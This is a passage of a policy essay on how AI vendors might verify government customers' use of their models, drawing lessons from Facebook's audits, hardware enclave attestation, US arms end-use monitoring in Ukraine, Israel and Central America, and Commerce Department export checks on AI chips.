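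In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies of the data had survived. Facebook sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, asked them to leave so it could do its own search. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress the next month that taking the firm's word had been a mistake. The regulator fined Facebook £500,000 that October, finding among other things that the company had done too little to make sure those holding the data had deleted it.

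Facebook had an outside auditor throughout this period. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, required the company to have its privacy program assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had known about the Cambridge Analytica problem for more than half of that time. PwC's job was to assess Facebook's controls, not to check what was on Cambridge Analytica's servers.

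In its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, the FTC tried to fix both kinds of check. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and was personally liable for a false certificate. The outside assessor had to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's management said. A 90-day certificate from DoD would be more credible with a similar rule, such as one requiring an inspector general to test a few randomly chosen offices each quarter.

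### How hardware attestation works

Secure hardware offers a way to check some facts without trusting a signature from the company or the agency. Many modern processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or change it. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about what is running inside. This takes three steps:

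1. When the enclave starts, the chip measures the software by calculating a hash of what it has loaded. Changing one line of the program changes the hash.
2. The chip puts the hash in a short report and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The program can add information of its own to the report, such as a test result.
3. A verifier compares the hash with that of the program the parties approved, and uses the hardware maker's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine.

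The verifier does not need to see the data the program worked on. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this property to test a model when its owner would not reveal the weights and the auditor would not reveal the test questions. Each side checks the enclave's report, encrypts its files and sends them in. The enclave runs the test and releases one combined result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. Later users can get proof that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

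Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three standard tests. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. They expect a version on secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. They also noted in 2025 that the largest models must be split across several GPUs, which secure GPUs did not yet support.

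### An example on a closed network

The method in *Attestable Audits* tests models, but it could also monitor their use. For example, the vendor and DoD could use it to show that a surveillance classifier checks every request to a model on a classified network, without letting the vendor read the requests.

They first agree on a short program that passes each request to the classifier, counts the request, counts an alarm if the score is above a set threshold, and then lets the model answer. DoD's engineers read the code to confirm that it reports only totals and cannot block anything. Both sides calculate the program's hash, which also covers the classifier and the threshold, so DoD cannot raise the threshold later without changing the hash.

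The vendor delivers the model's weights encrypted. A key service on DoD's network, itself running in an enclave, releases the key only to an enclave running the approved program. This supports the word "every," because nobody can use this copy of the model without going through the classifier. The key service has to work automatically, because if the vendor held the key, it could refuse to supply it after a restart and would have the kill switch DoD feared.

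At the end of November, the program reports 3,000,000 requests and 3,060 alarms, and the chip signs the report. A DoD official sends it to the vendor under a release rule in the contract. The vendor checks the hash and the signature, and confirms that it has a report for every time the program started. Without that last check, someone could restart the program after a week with many alarms and erase the count, because the enclaves in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype keep nothing in memory after a session ends. The key service can prevent this by numbering each start.

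If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, about 3,000 false alarms are expected, so November's total is normal. A total of 9,400 in December would give the vendor a reason to ask for an examination. A small project that caused 50 alarms would go unnoticed among the false ones unless the program also reported totals for each office under a code name.

This arrangement gives the vendor more than it had with Claude Gov, whose risk scores it never received, and lets DoD show that it has not tampered with the scores. But an attestation proves only that the approved classifier ran, so the parties would still have to test the classifier's accuracy before approving it and after each update.

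The parties also have to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, that is Amazon, whose cloud company is one of the eight that signed agreements with DoD in May 2026. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. They warn that this increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any of the systems could expose the data.

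The guarantee is also weaker when the party being checked holds the hardware, as DoD would on its own closed network. A neutral host would strengthen the evidence, but DoD is unlikely to accept one for its most secret work.

DoD could also use a different model from the one being monitored. The chip receipts described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would reveal this, but only on chips that DoD had declared.

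Even a perfect attestation proves only which code ran, not why anyone sent the request. To learn what caused the 9,400 alarms in December, the vendor would have to ask DoD, and the answer would be most useful from an inspector general who had read the project files.

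## Inspecting on site: evidence from arms transfers

An inspector general can read an agency's project files because both belong to the same government. A seller that wants to check on another government needs that government's permission. The United States has long needed such permission for the weapons it has supplied to more than 100 foreign partners. It requires these partners to accept limits on use, and it posts officials abroad whose duties include checking that they comply.

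### The duty to monitor

Congress made these checks a legal duty in 1996, when it added section 40A to the Arms Export Control Act. The president must run a program that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients follow US rules on use, transfer and security, and that they use the equipment for the purposes the United States intended when providing it. The law covers misuse as well as diversion. According to the U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*, it also ties monitoring to standards for identifying high-risk exports, so officials do not have to check every export.

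The State Department and DoD share responsibility for monitoring US arms transfers, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which covers aid to Ukraine. When a foreign buyer deals directly with an American manufacturer, the State Department licenses the export and checks some of the deals through a program called Blue Lantern. When the US government sells or donates the equipment, DoD monitors it through a program called Golden Sentry. The Commerce Department separately checks civilian goods that have military uses.

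In government sales, the buyer agrees to the limits in a letter of offer and acceptance, and often in a broader agreement between the two countries. If neither lists permitted purposes, the buyer must keep to those in the Act, according to GAO. These include internal security and legitimate self-defense, terms about as open to dispute as "any lawful use."

### A Blue Lantern check

Suppose an American company applies for a license to ship 200 night-vision sights to a foreign dealer, who says the buyer is the national police. The State Department compares the names on the application with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. If the dealer's name matches, a licensing officer may ask the US embassy to investigate. Embassy staff might call the police to confirm the order, visit the dealer and look at the storeroom.

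If the police have never heard of the order, State closes the case as "unfavorable." It can then refuse the license, take the dealer off the application, add the dealer to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. State can also run a check after it grants a license or after the goods arrive. A later check can reveal more about what the buyer does with the sights, but State can no longer refuse the license.

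*Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes the State Department's results for fiscal year 2025. Figures for earlier years come from that summary, from the firm's *Defense export checks find continued problems*, and from WTTL's *Blue Lantern end use monitoring report*.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Checks closed | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
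| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | More than a third |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

The 2025 rate works out to about 95 unfavorable cases. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason, with 55 cases. In 29 cases State had damaging information about the foreign party or considered it unreliable, in 20 it could not confirm the order or the delivery, in 9 it could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in 5 the storage was not secure. The counts add up to 118, so some cases must have had more than one reason.

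Few of these reasons prove that someone misused a weapon. A dealer who refuses to answer may be hiding a diversion or may just resent the questions. The State Department can treat silence as a bad result because the dealer wants the license. An AI vendor could write the same rule into a contract, so that failing to answer an auditor within 30 days counts against the customer.

### What the unfavorable rate can't reveal

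Blue Lantern's 390 checks cover about 2% of export license applications, assuming State decides around 20,000 a year, roughly its recent volume. State also reviewed 173,514 watch-list name matches in 2025, or about 445 for every check it began.

State picks cases that already look suspicious, so the 27% is not an estimate of how many exports go wrong. If 2% of the applications it did not check would also have come back unfavorable, the rate for all 20,000 would be about 2.5%. If 10% of them would have, the overall rate would be about 10.3%, and Blue Lantern would still report 27%.

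The same problem affects comparisons between years. The drop from more than a third to 27% might mean that buyers had become more honest. But State also began about a third more checks in 2025, and if the additional checks covered less suspicious cases, the rate would have fallen without any change in buyers' behavior.

The State Department could estimate the overall rate of unfavorable results by checking randomly chosen applications. If 5 of 100 came back unfavorable, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. An auditor of AI use would also need random checks to estimate how common breaches are, because flagged accounts aren't a representative sample.

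Blue Lantern also depends on access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the State Department suspended routine checks there and verified transactions by consulting the Ukrainian embassy in Washington. This was a sensible stopgap, but it relied on the customer's own government to vouch for the customer. Limited site visits resumed the next fiscal year.

### Routine and enhanced monitoring

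Golden Sentry relies on DoD officials at US embassies, who also manage arms sales and deal with the local military. Most equipment gets only routine monitoring, which requires the officials to check at least one US-supplied item each quarter. They do this during other work. On one visit GAO observed, they looked at helicopters in for maintenance, then recorded on a form that they had found no potential violation.

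DoD requires enhanced monitoring for items that contain sensitive technology, are especially easy to divert or misuse, or could do serious harm if lost. Twenty-one types of items meet this standard, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and portable night-vision devices. In peacetime, officials must count these items by serial number within 90 days of arrival and every year after that, and inspect the places where the recipient stores them. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

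The rules apply until the end of an item's life. A recipient needs written permission from the State Department to dispose of a specially tracked item, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025).

### Counting weapons in Ukraine and Israel

The war in Ukraine tested this system. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion (59%) of the $1.699 billion in specially tracked items sent to Ukraine.

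The auditors also drew a statistical sample of 303 items from DoD's database and looked for inventories done between February 2022 and March 2023. DoD staff had counted 15 of the items in Ukraine and 47 in a neighboring country, and Ukrainian forces had counted another 73. As of April 1, 2023, inventories were overdue for 192 of the 303. DoD had too few people at the supply hubs, its staff could not move freely in Ukraine, and until December 2022 it had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone.

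The $1 billion figure is the value of overdue items, meaning those that nobody counted on time, though some people read it as the value of missing weapons. An overdue item may be in a warehouse, or a soldier may have used it in combat. The auditors said that determining whether anyone had diverted weapons was beyond the scope of their work.

The records then improved quickly. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, even as the value of the tracked items rose to about $2.6 billion. DoD improved its own procedures, but a main cause of the drop was that Ukraine began sending quarterly inventories.

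When Ukraine reports that it has fired a missile, DoD marks the missile inactive and takes it off the overdue list, and nobody can inspect it afterwards. This makes a shorter overdue list harder to interpret. The reports were still useful because DoD compared them with its own database and with earlier reports. It found 421 items that Ukraine had first listed as lost, destroyed or used and later listed as on hand. These may have been honest mistakes, which are easy to make in a war, but DoD would have had trouble finding them from a single report.

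DoD's database had no inventory data for 30% of the American-made weapons that allies had passed on to Ukraine with US approval, because State and DoD had no agreement to tell the relevant embassy offices about each approved transfer. An AI vendor could lose track of a model in the same way if an integrator set it up for another agency and told its own customer but not the vendor.

In November 2024, DoD had records for 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza, according to a partly redacted audit by DoD's inspector general described in *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into combat. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime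 conditions.

The Israel audit warned that adversaries could get hold of the weapons and learn how American technology works. That risk is serious, and counting serial numbers is a reasonable defense against it. But even if DoD had located every item, the inventory would not have recorded what Israel had aimed the weapons at. The list of specially tracked items in the January 2024 Ukraine evaluation omits ordinary 500- and 2,000-pound bombs, whose technology is old.

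### Looking for misuse

GAO's 2022 report on Central America found that DoD's monitoring was not designed to detect whether partners used equipment for unauthorized purposes, even though section 40A requires reasonable assurance that they use it as authorized. GAO recommended that DoD evaluate whether Golden Sentry could provide that assurance. Two years later, DoD said it was working with State on a study.

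The Jeeps that circled the US embassy in Guatemala in 2018 came from a fleet of 220 that the United States had supplied since 2013, according to Air Force Times' *US donated military vehicles misused in Guatemala, watchdog says* (2022). Allegations of misuse continued until October 2021. DoD and State at first recorded only one allegation, but GAO found that they had reviewed at least five. Neither department had a policy for recording allegations, so neither could easily spot a pattern.

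US officials asked Guatemala to move the remaining Jeeps from the police-led task force to the military. Guatemala agreed, but the transfer was still pending in July 2022, according to The Hill's *Guatemala used US-sourced jeeps to ‘intimidate’ US Embassy*. By then, nearly four years had passed since the embassy incident, which American diplomats could have seen from their windows.

Yemen was a harder case because the alleged misuse took place in a war, far from American officials. In 2022 GAO also reviewed US military support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose airstrikes in Yemen had killed many civilians. DoD had administered at least $54.6 billion of this support from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. Despite many reports of these deaths, DoD had not reported any possible unauthorized use of the equipment, and State could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

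The State Department added a different kind of review in 2023. When it receives a report that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons, officials try to establish whether a US weapon was involved, then assess whether the recipient may have broken its agreement, and decide how to respond. Because this review starts from a reported harm, it can find misuse that a warehouse inspection would miss, but only if someone notices the harm and reports it.

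GAO's 2025 report shows how varied those sources are. DoD was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds as of February 2025. Embassy officials detected many of them, but 12 were reported by news or social media, 15 by the recipients themselves and 2 through intelligence channels. An auditor of AI systems could expect fewer tips from outsiders, because a system that matches phone records doesn't leave public evidence such as wreckage or a video, as weapons often do.

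Embassy officials also had reasons not to report violations. DoD's manual tells them to report every potential violation immediately, but a DoD official told GAO that they might not tell State about poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. In another case, DoD officials spent more than a year gathering facts before notifying State. Some discretion makes sense, since minor problems such as the wrong lock on a storage door don't need a diplomatic investigation, but State had never defined which incidents it wanted reported.

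### What happens after a report

State's investigations were often slow or undocumented. Of the 53 cases still open in DoD's tracker, State had known about 23 for more than three years. One case concerned a 2020 allegation that a US military vehicle had reached a terrorist organization. The State official responsible told GAO in March 2025 that he did not remember it.

GAO chose 12 incidents for closer study. The State Department could document its findings or actions for only two. While the 12 incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. This suggests that an open investigation rarely delays a large sale. The sales were not necessarily wrong, because some incidents may have been minor or falsely reported.

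Under the law, a country that commits a substantial violation can lose its eligibility for American arms, although the president can keep some sales going by certifying that a cutoff would significantly harm US security. The State Department has also used milder measures. After confirming one unauthorized transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

The State Department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. The law requires a prompt report when a substantial violation "may have occurred," but department officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed the violation. An AI contract could allow the same delay if it required notice of a "breach" without saying how much evidence was enough. Notice would be harder to delay if the contract required it within ten days of an unexplained cluster of surveillance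 alerts.

In one of the 12 incidents, DoD reported that a country might be using an American-supplied aircraft for unauthorized purposes. State found no violation because the sale document was vague about what the country could do with the aircraft, and told the embassy to clarify the requirements.

### Israel's assurances

In February 2024 the Biden administration tried to deal with misuse more directly by issuing National Security Memorandum 20. The memorandum required countries receiving US weapons to give credible and reliable written assurances that they would follow international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and would not arbitrarily restrict US-supported humanitarian aid. The State and Defense Departments then had to report to Congress on countries in active conflict.

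Their report of May 10, 2024 covered seven countries, including Israel. It said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in Gaza in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practices for protecting civilians. But it did not link specific weapons to specific unlawful strikes, and it said Israel had not shared the complete information needed to do so. It still accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, so deliveries under the policy could continue.

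Critics thought the two conclusions contradicted each other. The administration argued that facts are hard to establish in an active war, that Hamas operated among civilians, and that Israel had its own system for investigating its soldiers. Whichever side was right, an outsider judging whether a strike was lawful needs to know what the commander expected to hit and how many civilians he thought were nearby, and Israel held those records. Even a complete list of bombs by serial number, which might have linked a fragment to a delivery, would not have shown why a pilot dropped the bomb.

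The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025 and a year later issued an order called "Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy." According to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*, the order's new measures include a catalogue of weapons the government wants allies to buy, a review of its enhanced-monitoring policies, and changes to the process for passing weapons to third countries. None of these measures restores the written assurances on humanitarian law. The older duties in the Arms Export Control Act, including section 40A, did not depend on the memorandum.

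### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland and Germany also inspect some weapons after delivery, on a much smaller scale. Switzerland began after a photograph from Syria in 2012 showed Swiss-made hand grenades. Switzerland had sold the grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003, and the Emirates had given some to Jordan, from where they reached Syria. Before a sale, the foreign government now signs a declaration that gives Swiss officials the right to inspect the weapons after delivery.

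In 2015, Germany decided to try similar inspections, and it carried out the first in India in 2017. It concentrates on small arms sold to governments outside the European Union and NATO. The buyer consents to inspections in its end-use certificate and can be denied future licenses if it refuses one. German inspectors check whether the weapons are still in the country and still with the buyer named in the certificate.

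Both countries send officials from the capital, usually joined by embassy staff. This may make it easier for them to report an awkward finding than for an American officer who has to keep working with the same generals. But their inspections share Golden Sentry's main limit, which is that finding every rifle in the armory does not rule out misuse.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice to copy from arms transfers is getting consent to inspections before the sale. Foreign armies admit American inspectors to their arsenals because they agreed to it when they wanted the weapons. An AI vendor's best chance to secure inspection rights is also before it signs the contract. DoD could object that a company has no standing to inspect a sovereign government, and that an AI contractor is not a foreign policy authority. The contract could partly answer this objection by naming a cleared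 inspector whom both sides accept, rather than an employee of the vendor.

The inspector should not depend on the goodwill of the office under inspection. Embassy officials who sell weapons, maintain relationships and report violations have conflicting jobs, and the engineers whom OpenAI may place at military commands would face a similar conflict. The engineers could pass on what they notice, but someone else should write the findings and choose which offices to visit. Some of those offices should be chosen at random, so that inspectors can draw some conclusions about the offices they don't visit.

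Registers can also be used for AI contracts. DoD could keep a list of every network, office and integrator with access to a model, and update it before each new deployment. The vendor or cloud host would keep its own list, and the inspector would compare the two every quarter. If DoD listed 40 offices and the host's records showed 43, the inspector would visit the three missing from DoD's list. Ukraine's 421 corrected entries are a good reason to repeat the comparison, even with a cooperative customer.

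The leverage that arms sellers have through future sales carries over only partly to AI. Armies depend on suppliers for years after a purchase. Ukraine, for example, still needs foreign help with major repairs to its Patriot air-defense systems. Military AI users depend on suppliers too, because a model without updates soon falls behind. But eight companies signed agreements with DoD in May 2026, so a vendor that withholds an update may lose the work to another. And the $46 billion in approvals suggests that even a seller with far more leverage often prefers to keep selling.

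Serial-number checks do not carry over from missiles to AI models. An inspector who counts a missile in one warehouse knows it is not in another, but a model's weights can be in many places at once, and every exact copy has the same hash. The vendor could tie each authorized copy to particular secure hardware, as in the encrypted-delivery arrangement on a closed network, but that would control where the model can run, which a warehouse count does not do for missiles.

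An on-site inspection also reveals much less about the use of AI than about the use of weapons. A Javelin missile in an unbroken container has not been fired, so counting missiles gives some evidence about their use, but a server looks the same after a million surveillance queries as it did on delivery. A visit can still check compliance with a system restriction, such as a ban on putting the model on drones, but it can't establish whether analysts used the model to track journalists.

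Unlike most weapons, an AI system can create a detailed record of its use in normal operation. Golden Sentry's inspectors usually have no record of each shot and the reason for it. Someone inspecting AI use could have the text of every request, the records the model retrieved and the project file for the work. A contract that provides for site visits should therefore also give the inspector the right to open the usage log on site and choose which entries to follow up.

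## Checking buyers before and after sale: evidence from export controls

An inspector with the right to read a customer's usage logs still needs the customer to provide access. The US Commerce Department has the same problem when it checks foreign companies that buy sensitive American goods. In 2022 it adopted a policy of penalizing companies where officials can't complete a check, even without evidence of misuse.

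The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses, such as machine tools and AI chips. Separate programs, Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry, cover weapons. BIS runs two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officials establish whether the buyer is genuine before the goods ship. In a post-shipment verification, they confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as intended.

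### What happens on a visit

Suppose an American company ships four precision machine tools to a factory in Turkey. A BIS specialist selects the shipment for a check because nearby dealers have resold similar tools to Russia, and asks the exporter for the license, invoice, shipping papers and photos of the tools. An export control officer, whom BIS has posted to a US embassy or consulate, helps arrange the visit with the host government. At the factory, the officer looks for the four machines, compares them with the papers and asks what the factory is making with them. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

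The table gives the results of checks that BIS recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The figures come from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026).

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is complying with the license and the rules | Nothing | 544 (80%) |
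| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the buyer to a watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 (6%) |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the buyer to the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List | 94 (14%) |

An "unverified" rating covers a factory that refuses entry, a company the officer can't find, and goods that nobody can account for. It lets BIS record an inconclusive check without calling it a pass or a violation. The State Department's Blue Lantern program counts refusals as unfavorable, so its 27% unfavorable rate is more comparable to BIS's combined rate of unverified and unfavorable results, about 20%, though the two agencies choose their targets differently.

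The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, which does not break them down by rating. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. Only 54 were pre-license checks, although BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025. BIS therefore did nearly all its checks when it could no longer stop the sale, and its leverage over a buyer depended on the buyer's next order.

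The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a small agency for this job. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found it had no long-term workforce plan. Only about a dozen of its staff were export control officers abroad in 2024. A trade lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that BIS was "chronically understaffed" and losing people. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS requested $239 million for defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, and it says it greatly expanded its enforcement staff in 2026.

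### Checks that nobody carried out

BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 through 2024, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The 2024 rate was about one check for every 10,000 exports. This ratio understates the coverage, because many exports are harmless goods that need no license.

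The auditors also found that nobody had carried out 23 of the 642 checks, which BIS managers learned only from the audit. Another 76 had stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. Partly because of these delays, BIS had left 13 Chinese parties with bad or incomplete results off its watch list, which triggers closer screening of future license applications. The case-tracking system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether anything had happened.

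BIS replied that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement, but it agreed to have supervisors track every check. If an AI contract calls for monthly audits, someone outside the audit team should likewise confirm that each audit took place.

### Sixty days, then sixty more

In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges BIS's visits, so a company willing to admit an inspector can still go unchecked. On October 7, 2022, BIS set two deadlines for such cases. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS generally starts adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List.

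The Unverified List is mostly an inconvenience for the companies on it. Exporters can't use license exceptions for a listed company and must get a signed statement from it about how it will use the goods. The Entity List can cut off a company's supply, because exporters need a license for whatever goods BIS specifies, often everything under its rules, and BIS often denies it. Exporters take the Entity List seriously because violations are expensive. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the list.

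The deadlines came from a memorandum, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) also changed its regulations to make a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. According to JD Supra, the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government blocked the check. This is harsh on a company whose government won't schedule a visit. Matthew Axelrod, BIS's enforcement chief at the time, defended it as a way to prevent the risk of diversion (Export Compliance Daily, 2022), a reason that applies even when the company is not at fault.

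The number of checks in China and Hong Kong then rose sharply. BIS approved 62 in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the announcement. The policy can't explain the whole increase, because China also ended its pandemic restrictions that winter, and the number fell to 174 the next year. But the timing is consistent with the policy having contributed, and in December 2022 BIS removed 27 parties, most of them Chinese, from the Unverified List after completing checks.

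Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. LexBlog describes these as the first listings under the new rule. The threat of listing gave Russia little reason to cooperate, because BIS was already refusing to license high-risk exports there.

BIS may no longer apply the two deadlines, because a later official could drop the memorandum's timetable without changing the regulations. The Unverified List itself is still in use. BIS revised it in April 2025, and the May 2026 audit treats it as a current tool.

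BIS has also been slow to use the lists. Of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia audit, only 8 led BIS to add a party to the Unverified List. In one case, a company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody did. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. Listing was optional in these cases, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of them.

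### One company on and off the list

In February 2022, BIS added two units of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes drugs for other firms, to the Unverified List. It did so because it had been unable to complete checks at the units, in Wuxi and Shanghai, during the pandemic. It had not found that the company misused American goods. The company's shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. The company said the goods at issue were controllers for bioreactors and certain filters.

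US officials later visited the Wuxi site, and BIS removed that unit from the list on October 7, the day it announced the deadlines. It removed the Shanghai unit in December. To get off the list, the company had to complete the check but did not have to prove that it had never broken a rule. But investors had treated the listing as an accusation, which is a drawback of penalizing companies before anyone knows what they did.

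Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, fared worse. BIS added it to the Unverified List on October 7 and to the Entity List in December. BIS justified the second listing by citing the risk that the company would pass American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, so the case doesn't clearly show the effect of the deadlines.

### Smuggled AI chips

Advanced AI chips are the hardest current test of BIS's checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

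Since January 2025, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In the largest case, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

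Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators have noticed. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on public evidence such as press reports of individual deals. BIS's own checks, like Blue Lantern's, could not narrow it much because they target suspicious shipments.

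The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how little the public may learn from a visit. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check there in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The joint statement, 17 months later, confirmed a criminal investigation but did not give the check's result. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections. It has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could be useful, but it would be more convincing if BIS officers counted a sample of the chips again themselves.

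Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026) reports that Nvidia had few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales. Huang said in his written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. An AI vendor that bans a customer would also have to make sure that its integrators and cloud hosts stop serving that customer.

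### Locating a chip

Congress may soon require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for these chips. The mechanism could be site inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

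One kind of location signal relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in fiber-optic cable cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, so they would have to copy the chip's secret signing key to fake a nearby location.

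The chip industry's trade group called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them.

Inspections could also be evaded, since a data center that knows the date of an audit could move chips in or out beforehand. The House committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require random or short-notice ones, according to Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security measures competing for a place in the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

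### What the chip computes

A chip can be in its approved location and still be used for forbidden work. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An officer visiting one of those data centers could account for every chip by serial number without learning who was using them.

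The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exemption on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that take on such customers later also need a license, and those that already served them have 90 days to get one.

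To enforce this, BIS needs to know who rents the chips, who owns the renter and how much computing it uses. The rule makes data centers investigate their customers' ownership. It also exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, so the legal status of two identical racks can depend on what software they run, which an officer can't tell by looking at them. The threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the threshold.

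BIS can demand better evidence as a condition of a license. A program it created in 2024 for approved data centers required operators to disclose their customers and accept on-site reviews. In its annual report, BIS promises "strong security conditions" for chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but doesn't list them.

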